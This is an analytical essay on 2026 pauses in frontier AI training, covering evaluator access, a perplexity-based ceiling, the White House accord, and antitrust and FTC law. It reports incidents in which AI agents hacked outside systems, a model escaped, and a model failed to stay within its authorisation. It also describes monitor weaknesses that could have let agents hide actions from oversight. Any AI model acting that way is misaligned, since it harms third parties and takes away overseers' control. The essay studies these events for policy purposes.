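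These results are the best argument for short pauses. The agents found real weaknesses, and OpenAI fixed them before it exposed the same systems to more training. But the public did not learn until 23 October that training had resumed three weeks earlier. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, reported that they had found several more weaknesses during an earlier review, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but neither group had verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

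OpenAI had finished GPT-6.1 Astra and planned to launch it in October, but withheld it because the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. The Wall Street Journal reported the decision on 28 September.

#### Anthropic in the summer and in November

After finding that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests, Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, paused the training environments it considered riskier. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and gave its pretraining researchers security work. Each reassigned team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old job. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) said of both companies that "neither is stopping".

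The November delay concerned pretraining, where the main dangers are instead theft of the finished model and faults in how it is built that may be harder to correct later. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic used the time to move dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security, with more than 100 others to follow. It also moved sensitive training to isolated computer clusters and dealt with over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

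Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research had continued and would make up for some of the delay, though by no means all. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. It now waits two weeks after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model in research on more capable successors.

### Incidents had more effect than appeals

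Some people in the industry credited the employees' statement with the August pauses. Fortune reported that a commentator known as Roon, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, asked whether the pauses were a success for "Pacing the Frontier" and suggested acting before a loss of control next time.

OpenAI attributed its pause to the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra, and either would have been reason enough. A company whose agents have just attacked strangers' computers risks lawsuits and investigations if it happens again. The statement came three weeks before OpenAI announced the pause, so it could have contributed too. It may have made it easier for managers to tell customers and investors about a pause they already needed.

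The September pause is slightly better evidence of whether appeals work. Altman agreed with Amodei on 12 September that the industry should slow down, but OpenAI kept training its best models for eight more days, until one of them escaped. This suggests that OpenAI stopped because of the escape rather than the agreement. Altman may still have been sincere, since eight days is a short time to reorganise a company's research.

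The evidence on Meta is limited. In early August the company said that one of its recently released models had got into a third party's computer system, so Meta already had its own warning when Zuckerberg spoke about the Muse delay.

Only Anthropic's November delay did not follow an incident, according to Amodei. It is the best candidate for restraint that followed an appeal, but Amodei made that appeal himself when he publicly asked competitors to slow down. They would have had little reason to listen if his own company had changed nothing, so a public appeal may put the most pressure on the person who makes it.

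### Whether rivals followed

No company is known to have paused because a competitor had. In August the journalist Alex Heath wondered whether Anthropic would match OpenAI's hold on its largest run. Heath (2026) offered several possible reasons it had not: its safety work might be ahead, its internal models might be too weak to show the same problems, or it might be seeing warning signs it had not discussed. Anthropic disclosed pauses at the end of that month, but in response to break-ins by its own models.

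In September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on the third day of OpenAI's second pause. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was delaying its pretraining. On 30 November, hours after Anthropic announced the delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a proposal for limits on superintelligence but did not announce a similar delay.

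These launches don't prove that competitors were exploiting the pauses. Companies prepare a release for months, and Anthropic could hardly have built Opus 5.5 in the two days after OpenAI stopped. But postponing a launch would have been an obvious way for Google or Anthropic to show that they would match a competitor's restraint.

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused, although neither had any assurance that the other would. In a prisoner's dilemma, that would be a mistake. They probably paused because a company gets much of the benefit of improving its own security. If its agents escape less often and thieves can't steal its models, it is better off whatever its competitors do. But this reason for pausing lasts only while there are security problems worth fixing, and it doesn't apply to slowing down so that society can catch up.

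### What the pauses cost

OpenAI said the stricter standards had imposed significant costs and delays on its frontier research. Brockman said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. New monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the work it covers.

Unlike the pauses, monitoring remains a burden after training resumes. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's head of research, said the company would meet higher safety standards "even when doing so affects the pace of our internal development" (Outlook Business, *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*).

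The loss in sales seems to have been much smaller. Altman said on 7 August that OpenAI needed "a little" longer to release Astra safely, and the first customers had it within four weeks. OpenAI's two pauses in reinforcement learning lasted only 25 days in total, and customers could use its existing models throughout.

Skipping GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost more, because OpenAI had already paid to build it and lost whatever it would have earned before GPT-6.2 Astra took its place. GPT-6.2 filled the gap in the catalogue but didn't necessarily make up the lost time, since it might have been ready sooner, or been more capable, if OpenAI's researchers had not spent the autumn on security. Only OpenAI can estimate that effect, and outsiders can't tell from a model's release whether it is late.

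#### Six weeks of delay, two or three days of difference

Delaying a training run delays AI progress by less than the length of the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimated the effect with a model built by the AI Futures Project. In the median result, Anthropic's six-week delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, about 5% to 7% of the delay. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

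The effect is small largely because staff can keep testing ideas on existing models during the delay. When the big training run starts, it can use better methods than it would have had in November.

Lifland expects Anthropic's 14-day rule to slow AI progress more than the pretraining delay would. If the company applied the rule throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would arrive about two weeks later at the median, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The rule has a larger effect because it applies again to every model that advances the frontier, while the pretraining delay happens only once.

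These figures come from a model with very wide uncertainty. Lifland favours a far longer pause, though he called the essay a step in the right direction. Even if his estimate of the six-week delay's effect were five times too low, the true figure would be about two weeks. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

A delay can be useful even if it barely changes when a model's capabilities arrive. If Anthropic's next model is harder to steal in January than it would have been in November, the six-week delay has reduced the risk of theft.

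### The sceptics and the companies' reply

Tech Trenches makes the most detailed case against taking the November delay seriously. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the new run begin. The company alone decides when its security is good enough. Meanwhile it kept releasing products, with Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

The post also points to Anthropic's financial interests. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and announced the delay 11 days later. Yet it had already disclosed in its 26 October prospectus that it had "recently" put off a pretraining run by more than a month, and had listed this among the risks to investors. The blogger's reading is that Anthropic presented the same delay as a danger before the listing and as leadership after it.

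The blogger concedes that the prospectus supports Anthropic's claim that there was a delay. A company can face legal penalties for lying in a prospectus, so Anthropic probably did not invent the delay for the essay.

According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic's warnings keep coming close to launches and fundraising, such as ten days before Opus 5.5 or 11 days after the listing. This timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because the post lists four launch or fundraising dates between 1 September and 30 November (22 September, 26 October, 9 November and 19 November), and about 77% of the days in that period fall within 11 days of at least one of them. A warning published on a random day would therefore usually look suspicious too.

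The share price is also ambiguous evidence. Heath had suggested in August that a listed company would see a strong market reaction if it held back training as OpenAI had. When Anthropic, by then listed, announced its delay, its shares rose about 7%. Index funds had to buy Anthropic shares that day, so it is unclear how much the essay contributed. But investors evidently did not see a six-week delay as a serious loss, and delaying pretraining also postpones a very large expense.

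The companies don't dispute that the pauses were short and partial, and Amodei and Altman had both said that pacing did not mean stopping. But they deny that the pauses were easy. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, and Altman wrote that no amount of competitive pressure "should justify recklessness". Amodei also agrees with the sceptics about the limits of self-regulation, and wrote that nobody should trust it as "a complete solution".

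Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes a position between the two. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice. OpenAI's record fits this description too. It had little choice in September, after a model escaped, but it could probably have sold GPT-6.1 Astra and hoped for the best.

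The pause that set Anthropic back the most may be one it hardly advertised. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up a large part of a lead of several months. He disclosed this months after the delay, in a social media post that Tech Trenches calls defensive. If restraint were mainly marketing, one would expect Anthropic to have publicised a four-month delay at least as widely as a six-week one. But Amodei was again the source for both the dates and the size of the lead.

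## Checking compliance and the law on acting together

Most of what the public knows about the pauses of 2026 comes from the companies that paused. A competitor deciding whether to match a pause needs better evidence, and if the two companies agree to pause, they may break the law.

### What an outsider would have to see

Four things would show whether a developer is holding back: what it releases, how it uses its computing power, which training runs it has started, and what its staff do with unreleased models.

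| What to observe | Who can see it now | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Releases | Anyone | A company can keep training while it releases nothing |
| Computing use | The developer and, in part, its cloud supplier; outsiders can estimate a data centre's size from satellite images and power permits | The same chips can train models or serve customers |
| Training runs | The developer and any evaluators it admits | A company can split a large run into smaller ones or call it research |
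| Internal use of unreleased models | The developer and any evaluators it admits | The company chooses which records to show |

Suppose a data centre uses 60 megawatts to serve customers and 40 to train a model. If the company stops training and uses those chips to serve customers instead, the centre still uses 100 megawatts. The company can also hide a secret return to training by switching the chips back. Its cloud supplier may notice the change, but the supplier may also be an investor in the company or one of its competitors.

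Releases are easy to see but a poor guide to development. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the evaluation group METR learned of three unreleased models when it studied Anthropic's research this autumn. They had finished training in July, August–September and September–October. The acceleration that METR reported shows up only when these internal models are included. From released models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace, as Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

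The public learned about the July model on 5 November, more than three months after its training ended. That delay is longer than the two-month detection lag under which restraint could hold in the earlier example of an emergency likely to end soon. Evaluators could report much faster if they only had to say whether a run had started.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside expert who works inside an AI company, with access close to an employee's, to check its safety practices. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that these evaluators could observe models during training, speak directly to employees and verify that the company is keeping its safety commitments.

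Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit embedded evaluators. The table compares the three arrangements with the most detailed public terms.

| | OpenAI pilot with METR and Redwood | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Two researchers | Six | Six |
| Timing | 21 July to 11 August | Announced 15 October | Four months, agreed in November |
| Access | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
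| Restrictions | Escorts on site; devices stayed on the premises | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | OpenAI grants what each assessment needs |
| Publication | A broad summary, with no right to disclose redactions | No company veto over findings; METR can publicly dispute redactions | Two reports; OpenAI may not redact a finding just because it is unfavourable |

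Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms of the pilot, and Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes those of Anthropic's arrangement. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. The company is setting up three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need its approval to publish.

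The terms have improved since the summer, but only after a dispute. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their key findings without editorial control. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* quoted unnamed people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over publication as recently as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking to approve the full text of reports.

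OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of groups but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord, and Mowshowitz notes that it did not mention the pledge.

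None of these evaluators appears to have the job of checking a pause. OpenAI's four assessors are looking at alignment, meaning whether models do what their developers intend, and at safeguards. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR's two assessments at OpenAI concern the company's largest reinforcement learning run, so METR will know that the run exists. But an assessor that learns of a secret run may not be able to disclose it. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something, which would at least make readers suspicious.

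Redaction causes a similar problem. METR's study of Anthropic, which began before the embedded arrangement and is separate from it, drew on training and computing data, results from unreleased models, and staff interviews, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the company's heavy redactions in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) made the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give competitors "a roadmap", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This is a serious argument because evidence that a company is moving fast may also show others how to do it, and full transparency could then defeat the purpose of a slowdown.

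Readers must therefore rely on METR's judgement, and its record suggests that it is willing to criticise a company that gives it access. In May, METR (2026) concluded that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, objecting, among other things, to the small sample in a staff survey. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company's right to block publication need not lead to censorship. Anthropic had that right over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.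 However, outsiders might not hear about a review that a company did block.

### Audits, and who pays for them

An embedded evaluator can follow work as it happens and look for problems nobody expected. An auditor usually visits for a limited time and checks what a company did against a written standard. This makes audits cheaper and easier to compare, but an auditor can miss whatever happens between visits. For example, a company could start a forbidden training run a month after passing an honest audit.

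AI auditors also lack an agreed standard, whereas financial auditors apply accounting rules that companies did not write for themselves. If an AI company promises only to "pace" its work, an auditor can't determine how much training would break that promise. Some states have begun to regulate AI audits. California has created a process for validating AI auditors, and Illinois requires safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring.

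The companies also choose their evaluators and often pay them. Anthropic is paying Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will evaluate Anthropic's models. Both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion each in such work over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic's announcement described pooled or government funding as better.

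A field experiment on pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013), supports that view. Industrial plants there normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers and the regulator instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several rules together, it can't show how much the central pool achieved alone. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than a model's safety. But the experiment is good evidence that auditors who depend on their clients bias their reports in the clients' favor.

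### Prediction error as a measure of pace

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a number that outsiders could track without entering a laboratory. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he published measurements of how well the company's base models predict text. A base model is one that has been pretrained but not yet refined by reinforcement learning or other methods.

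A model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually came next probabilities p₁ to p_N, its average prediction error is

L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

L is the log-perplexity, and e^L is the perplexity. Lower values mean better predictions. If a model always gives the correct token a probability of one half, L is 0.69 and the perplexity is 2, the same as for a choice between two equally likely tokens.

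The table gives published log-perplexity values and converts them, assuming natural logarithms. Microsoft's figure comes from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.82 | 2.27 |
| OpenAI model that began making major mathematical discoveries | 0.76 | 2.14 |
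| Range where Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a level that none of them will cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, and then to agree on the next level. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not propose a first limit or a date.

Perplexity has a practical advantage over tests of what a model can do. Developers measure it throughout pretraining and can often forecast the final figure from smaller runs. A company could therefore see that it was approaching the limit and stop before it had a dangerous model, whereas it usually has to build a model before it can test the model's hacking ability.

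The measure's greatest weakness is that it doesn't capture anything after pretraining. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time, mostly because the company taught them to reason at length. A limit on perplexity would have allowed nearly all of that progress. If developers adopted one now, a company that reached it could move its chips from pretraining to reinforcement learning and make its models more dangerous without breaking the agreement.

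Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Developers divide text into tokens in different ways, and a model that uses longer tokens has more to predict at each step. Converting the error into bits per byte of text solves this part of the problem:

bits per byte = L / (ln 2 × average bytes per token)

Suppose one model has an error of 0.80 per token and its tokens average four bytes, while another has an error of 0.90 and its tokens average five. The second does better per byte, needing 0.26 bits to the first's 0.29, even though its error per token is higher. For this comparison to work, both developers would still have to use the same test text. OpenAI measured its models on its own internal code, which competitors are unlikely to have trained on but outsiders can't see. Microsoft could report a comparable figure because OpenAI let it use the same text and the two companies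 divide text into tokens in the same way.

The scale is also uneven. Some of any text is unpredictable, so the error can't fall to zero, and nobody knows what the minimum is. Pachocki warns that near the minimum, smaller gains in perplexity will correspond to larger increases in intelligence. A limit set slightly too low could then allow a very large increase. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that it tested on a small amount of text. Mowshowitz doubts Ord's explanation but doesn't rule it out.

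A binding limit would also lead companies to want a high score, whereas they normally want a low one because it impresses people. They could get a high score by reporting an older model's result or testing on text that their model predicts badly. An evaluator with access to the model could catch this by running the test independently, so the measure would work better alongside embedded evaluators than as a substitute for them.

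OpenAI still gave competitors useful information about its progress, which is some evidence that it is sincere. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, supported the initiative and published Microsoft's score. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to do the same. He notes that investors could sue Anthropic over figures missing from its prospectus, so it may be unable to publish safely until 14 December, when the quiet period after its stock market listing ends.

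### How companies kept their promises of 2023

In 2023 President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies, in two rounds in July and September. Apple joined in 2024, bringing the total to 16. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models before release, protect the models' weights from theft, and publish reports on what their models could do.

Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies using a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. They gave credit only for publicly disclosed conduct. OpenAI came first with 83%, but the average was just over 50%. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54%.

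The study measured how far the public could verify the companies' promises, not how far the companies kept them. A company that scored zero may have protected its models well and said nothing, perhaps to avoid helping thieves. This distinction does little to reassure rivals considering a joint slowdown, because they too can rely only on what they can verify.

The study can't show how well companies would keep a promise to slow down, because the 2023 commitments did not include one. Most of them were promises to do extra work, such as hiring testers or publishing a report. A company can do that work without giving up sales, so compliance with a promise to delay a model would probably be worse unless someone were checking.

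### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Amodei signed for Anthropic, Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Zuckerberg for Meta. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, also signed. Microsoft, which trains its own large models, did not sign.

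The text fits on a single page. The companies agreed to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release. Companies should watch for biological, chemical and cyber risks, and make sure their models don't hack into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes any problems.
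3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from everyone else and sees that the company fixes what they find.

These layers resemble the way large companies check their accounts. They could help expose a careless company, because problems can be reported to the board in several ways. But the accord does not require companies to slow down or withhold a model, so a company could train as fast as it likes and still comply in full. It also sets no penalties and names no enforcer. Business Standard points out that it does not appoint a common auditor or specify a method of testing. The signatories are to meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices.

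Trump called the accord "morally binding". His adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord leaves open whether Congress should eventually turn the measures into law. The FRONTIER Act, a bill Congress was considering in October, includes many of the same principles.

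### When breaking a promise is illegal

A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences, because the FTC can act against deceptive business practices under section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act. It generally has to show that a company made a claim, that the claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers, and that it was material, meaning likely to affect what they chose to buy.

If an AI company advertised that an independent auditor checks its controls under the accord, but had never hired one, the FTC would have a fairly simple case. The claim is specific and false, and a bank choosing an AI supplier might well care about it. A case against a company that promised to slow down and then sped up would be harder. "Pacing" has no fixed meaning, and customers may prefer the faster company. A promise about the future is also not deceptive just because the company later changes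 its mind. The FTC would have to show that the company never meant to keep the promise, or that it still claimed to be keeping the promise after it had stopped.

The law therefore punishes false claims about restraint more readily than it punishes ending restraint. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February, and because it did so openly, the change would have been hard to challenge as deception. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus that Amodei's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". The warning was legally sensible, but it also shows how liability can lead companies to promise less.

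The first penalty is usually mild. In 2020 the FTC accused Zoom, the video-calling company, of misleading users about its encryption. Zoom settled and had to improve its security, but paid no fine. The FTC can demand much more if a company breaks a settlement. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating a 2012 privacy order. A penalty that comes seven years after the order is far too late to deter a company worried about the next six months.

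State attorneys general can also act under their states' consumer protection laws. California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". That case concerns safety failures, not a broken promise to slow down.

### Why agreeing to slow down can break antitrust law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, including those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal without asking whether they did harm. Two AI companies that agree to delay their next models are limiting the supply of a new product. Violations can be crimes, and private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses.

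A concern for safety is a weak defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 a society of professional engineers defended its rule against competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that price competition would produce dangerous buildings. The court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so defendants could not justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself was harmful. The government has also used antitrust law against an alleged slowdown. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American car makers of conspiring to delay the development of pollution controls, and they settled the case without admitting wrongdoing.

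Some forms of cooperation are less risky. Courts judge industry safety standards more leniently, weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. A shared method of testing for hacking ability would probably survive a legal challenge, but a shared date for starting the next training run might not. Companies may also lobby together for a law that would slow everyone down, because the Supreme Court protects joint petitions to the government even when competitors' motives are selfish.

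Each company can also slow down independently, even if it expects others to follow. But announcing its plans publicly can create legal risk. In 2006 the FTC settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, whose chief executive had told analysts on a call the terms on which the company would end a price war. The FTC treated this as an invitation to its only rival to collude. A promise to pause if competitors pause too has a similar form, so it may carry the most legal risk even though it is the most useful kind of promise in a race.

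Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, according to Crowell & Moring. The firm warns that the regular meetings under the accord may raise further antitrust concerns. A president's signature on a voluntary document does not create an exemption from antitrust law. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it does not intend to challenge a plan, but private plaintiffs can still sue.

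### Section 708 of the Defense Production Act

Congress has already provided a way for competitors to cooperate in an emergency. Under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which also protected the lenders of 1951, companies can make a voluntary agreement with the government's approval. Unlike most of the act's powers, section 708 does not expire. The main steps are:

1. The president, or an official acting for him, finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defence or its preparedness programmes, and consults the industry.
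2. Officials announce and supervise the meetings where companies draft the agreement, and keep a record of them.
3. The sponsoring official certifies that the agreement is necessary. The attorney general, after consulting the chair of the FTC, must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would reasonably achieve the same purpose.
4. The government publishes and monitors the agreement, which lasts up to five years unless officials renew it.

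A company that follows the agreement has a defence against civil and criminal antitrust cases. It must prove that it acted within the agreement's terms, and it loses the defence if it used the agreement to evade antitrust law. It also gets some protection if following the agreement forces it to break a contract. That could matter to an AI developer that has promised customers a new model by a certain date.

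The Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 in 2020 for an agreement to make more medical supplies and get them to the right places during the pandemic. That use fits a law about production, but it is less certain whether the government could use section 708 for a slowdown. The act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, so an agreement to delay models that can attack power grids or banks might qualify. An agreement to slow AI progress in general would be harder to fit within that definition.

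The bigger obstacle is political, because Section 708 requires the president's approval and Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown. The attorney general would also have to consult Andrew Ferguson, whose agency is investigating several of the companies. As of early December, neither the administration nor Congress appears to have granted the exemption AI companies wanted. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not wait for one, and every pause so far has been one that a company could make alone.

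### Would a joint slowdown protect the largest companies?

Critics argue that a slowdown among the largest AI companies could consolidate their power just as many others are trying to catch up, as Allyn (2026) reported in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*. The leaders would face fewer new products from one another and could charge more for existing ones. They might also use their meetings to write standards that favor them. If every developer needed evaluators, isolated computers and a long safety case, OpenAI could afford them more easily than a company with 50 employees.

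The strength of this objection depends on what the companies agree to limit. Suppose the leader's models score 100 on a capability measure and a smaller company's score 80, and both improve by 20 points a year. If both agree to improve half as fast, they will have 120 and 100 after two years. The gap is unchanged, and the agreement has protected the leader from being overtaken. If they instead agree on a ceiling of 120, the leader reaches it after one year and has to wait, and the smaller company catches up a year later.

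Amodei's proposal is more open to the objection than Pachocki's because it included limits on the rate of progress, while Pachocki's is a series of ceilings. But under a ceiling, the leader still keeps its customers, data centres and well-known name, and a challenger can no longer win by building a much better model.

Defenders of a slowdown can reply that its rules need not apply to small companies. The government could require evaluators and safety cases only above a high capability threshold, so a start-up would pay for them only once its models became dangerous. This would reduce the cost of entering the industry, though companies approaching the threshold would still face a sudden increase in costs. Developers that release model weights freely are a harder case, because they can't recall a model once people have copied it. Exempting such models could undo the slowdown.

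Another reply is that racing concentrates power too. If AI speeds up AI research, the company with the best internal model and the most chips may pull further ahead every month until smaller rivals cannot catch up. METR's findings make this more plausible, since Anthropic was already using models that its competitors could not buy. But the lead may not compound, because followers can copy and distil what leaders release.

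Neither reply removes the conflict of interest when leading companies write the limits themselves. Section 708 addresses part of it by having officials attend meetings, requiring a search for less anticompetitive options and setting an expiry date. Smaller developers and customers could also help draft the agreement. The accord's regular meetings have none of these protections, and only its six signatories have agreed to attend.

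## What keeps restraint going after the emergency

OpenAI resumed training 11 days after it stopped in September, and Anthropic intends to begin its delayed run in January. Any restraint that lasts longer than such pauses will need a reason other than the alarm that prompted them.

### The part that fades and the part that stays

Some of the restraint that follows an appeal depends on attention, and it fades as people think about other things. The rest comes from lasting changes, such as a new habit, a replaced machine or a rule. If A is the part that depends on attention, B is the lasting part and h is the number of months in which attention halves, the restraint left after t months is

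R(t) = A × 2^(−t/h) + B

Suppose a campaign cuts consumption by 20%. Twelve of those percentage points depend on attention and halve every two months, while the other eight come from lasting changes and stay. After six months, the 12 points have shrunk to 1.5, so the total cut is 9.5%. After a year, it is about 8.2%, nearly all of it from the lasting changes.

B is hard to estimate from early measurements. A hypothetical second campaign also cuts consumption by 20%, but it changes nothing permanently, and attention to it halves every 3.6 months. After one month, both campaigns show a cut of about 16.5%. After two years, the first still saves 8% and the second almost nothing.

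In these terms, the appeals in Kyoto had a B near zero, while higher prices left about half of their effect in place.

B can change over time. It can shrink as machines wear out or legislatures repeal laws, and it can grow after the emergency if officials turn a temporary request into a permanent rule.

### Habits and equipment: Brazil in 2001

The best evidence that a short emergency can change household habits for years comes from Brazil, which in 2001 got most of its electricity from dams. After a drought left the reservoirs dangerously low, the government ran an energy-saving programme from June 2001 to February 2002. It excluded the South, where the reservoirs were full but the power lines could not carry much of the surplus to other regions.

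The programme was compulsory. Most households received a quota 20% below what they had used a year earlier. Heavy users who exceeded it paid steep surcharges, and utilities could cut off their supply. Small users who used less than their quota received a bonus. The government also ran a large publicity campaign urging households to save.

Costa and Gerard (2021), in *Hysteresis and the Welfare Effect of Corrective Policies*, measured the programme's effect by comparing utilities under it with those in the South. (Hysteresis is an effect that outlasts its cause.) The programme cut average household electricity use by roughly a quarter while it lasted, and about half of that reduction remained a decade later. Surveys of appliances suggest that households mostly changed how they used the equipment they had. Some, for example, stopped using a freezer and evidently found they could live without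 it.

Southern households saw the same news and may have saved a little too. If they did, the comparison understates the effect. A bigger worry is that the regions may have diverged over ten years for unrelated reasons, which makes the long-term figure less certain than the short-term one.

Habits formed in Brazil but not among the Kyoto households that received appeals, because Brazilians had to save every day for nine months, while the Kyoto group received only occasional requests. The penalties also kept Brazilians saving after the novelty had worn off, long enough for saving to become routine. The Brazilian case is therefore good evidence that restraint can outlast an emergency, but because it involved penalties, it is only weak evidence that restraint would last after an appeal alone.

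### Rules that replaced a pause

The recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974 lasted because scientists converted it into rules. In June 1976, about 16 months after the Asilomar conference, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued guidelines. The guidelines banned a few kinds of experiment and set laboratory precautions for the rest according to their risk. Each institution had to set up a committee to review its own research.

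The guidelines applied to institutions that took NIH money, and those that broke them could lose that money. Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, lost some of his grants after he used recombinant DNA in patients abroad in 1980 without approval. Private companies did not have to follow the guidelines, although many chose to.

NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1978, as evidence accumulated that most of the experiments were safe, and within a few years it had exempted the great majority. The guidelines and their procedure are still in force after about 50 years, though most of the original restrictions are gone. This is a success, because the biologists had asked for time to assess a danger and never meant to stop the research permanently.

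Turning voluntary restraint into rules went less smoothly after the H5N1 influenza research pause ended in January 2013. The US government had adopted some review rules by then, but the research largely resumed. In 2014, federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox. That October, the White House halted new funding for experiments expected to make influenza and two other viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease. It also asked scientists who already had funding to pause voluntarily.

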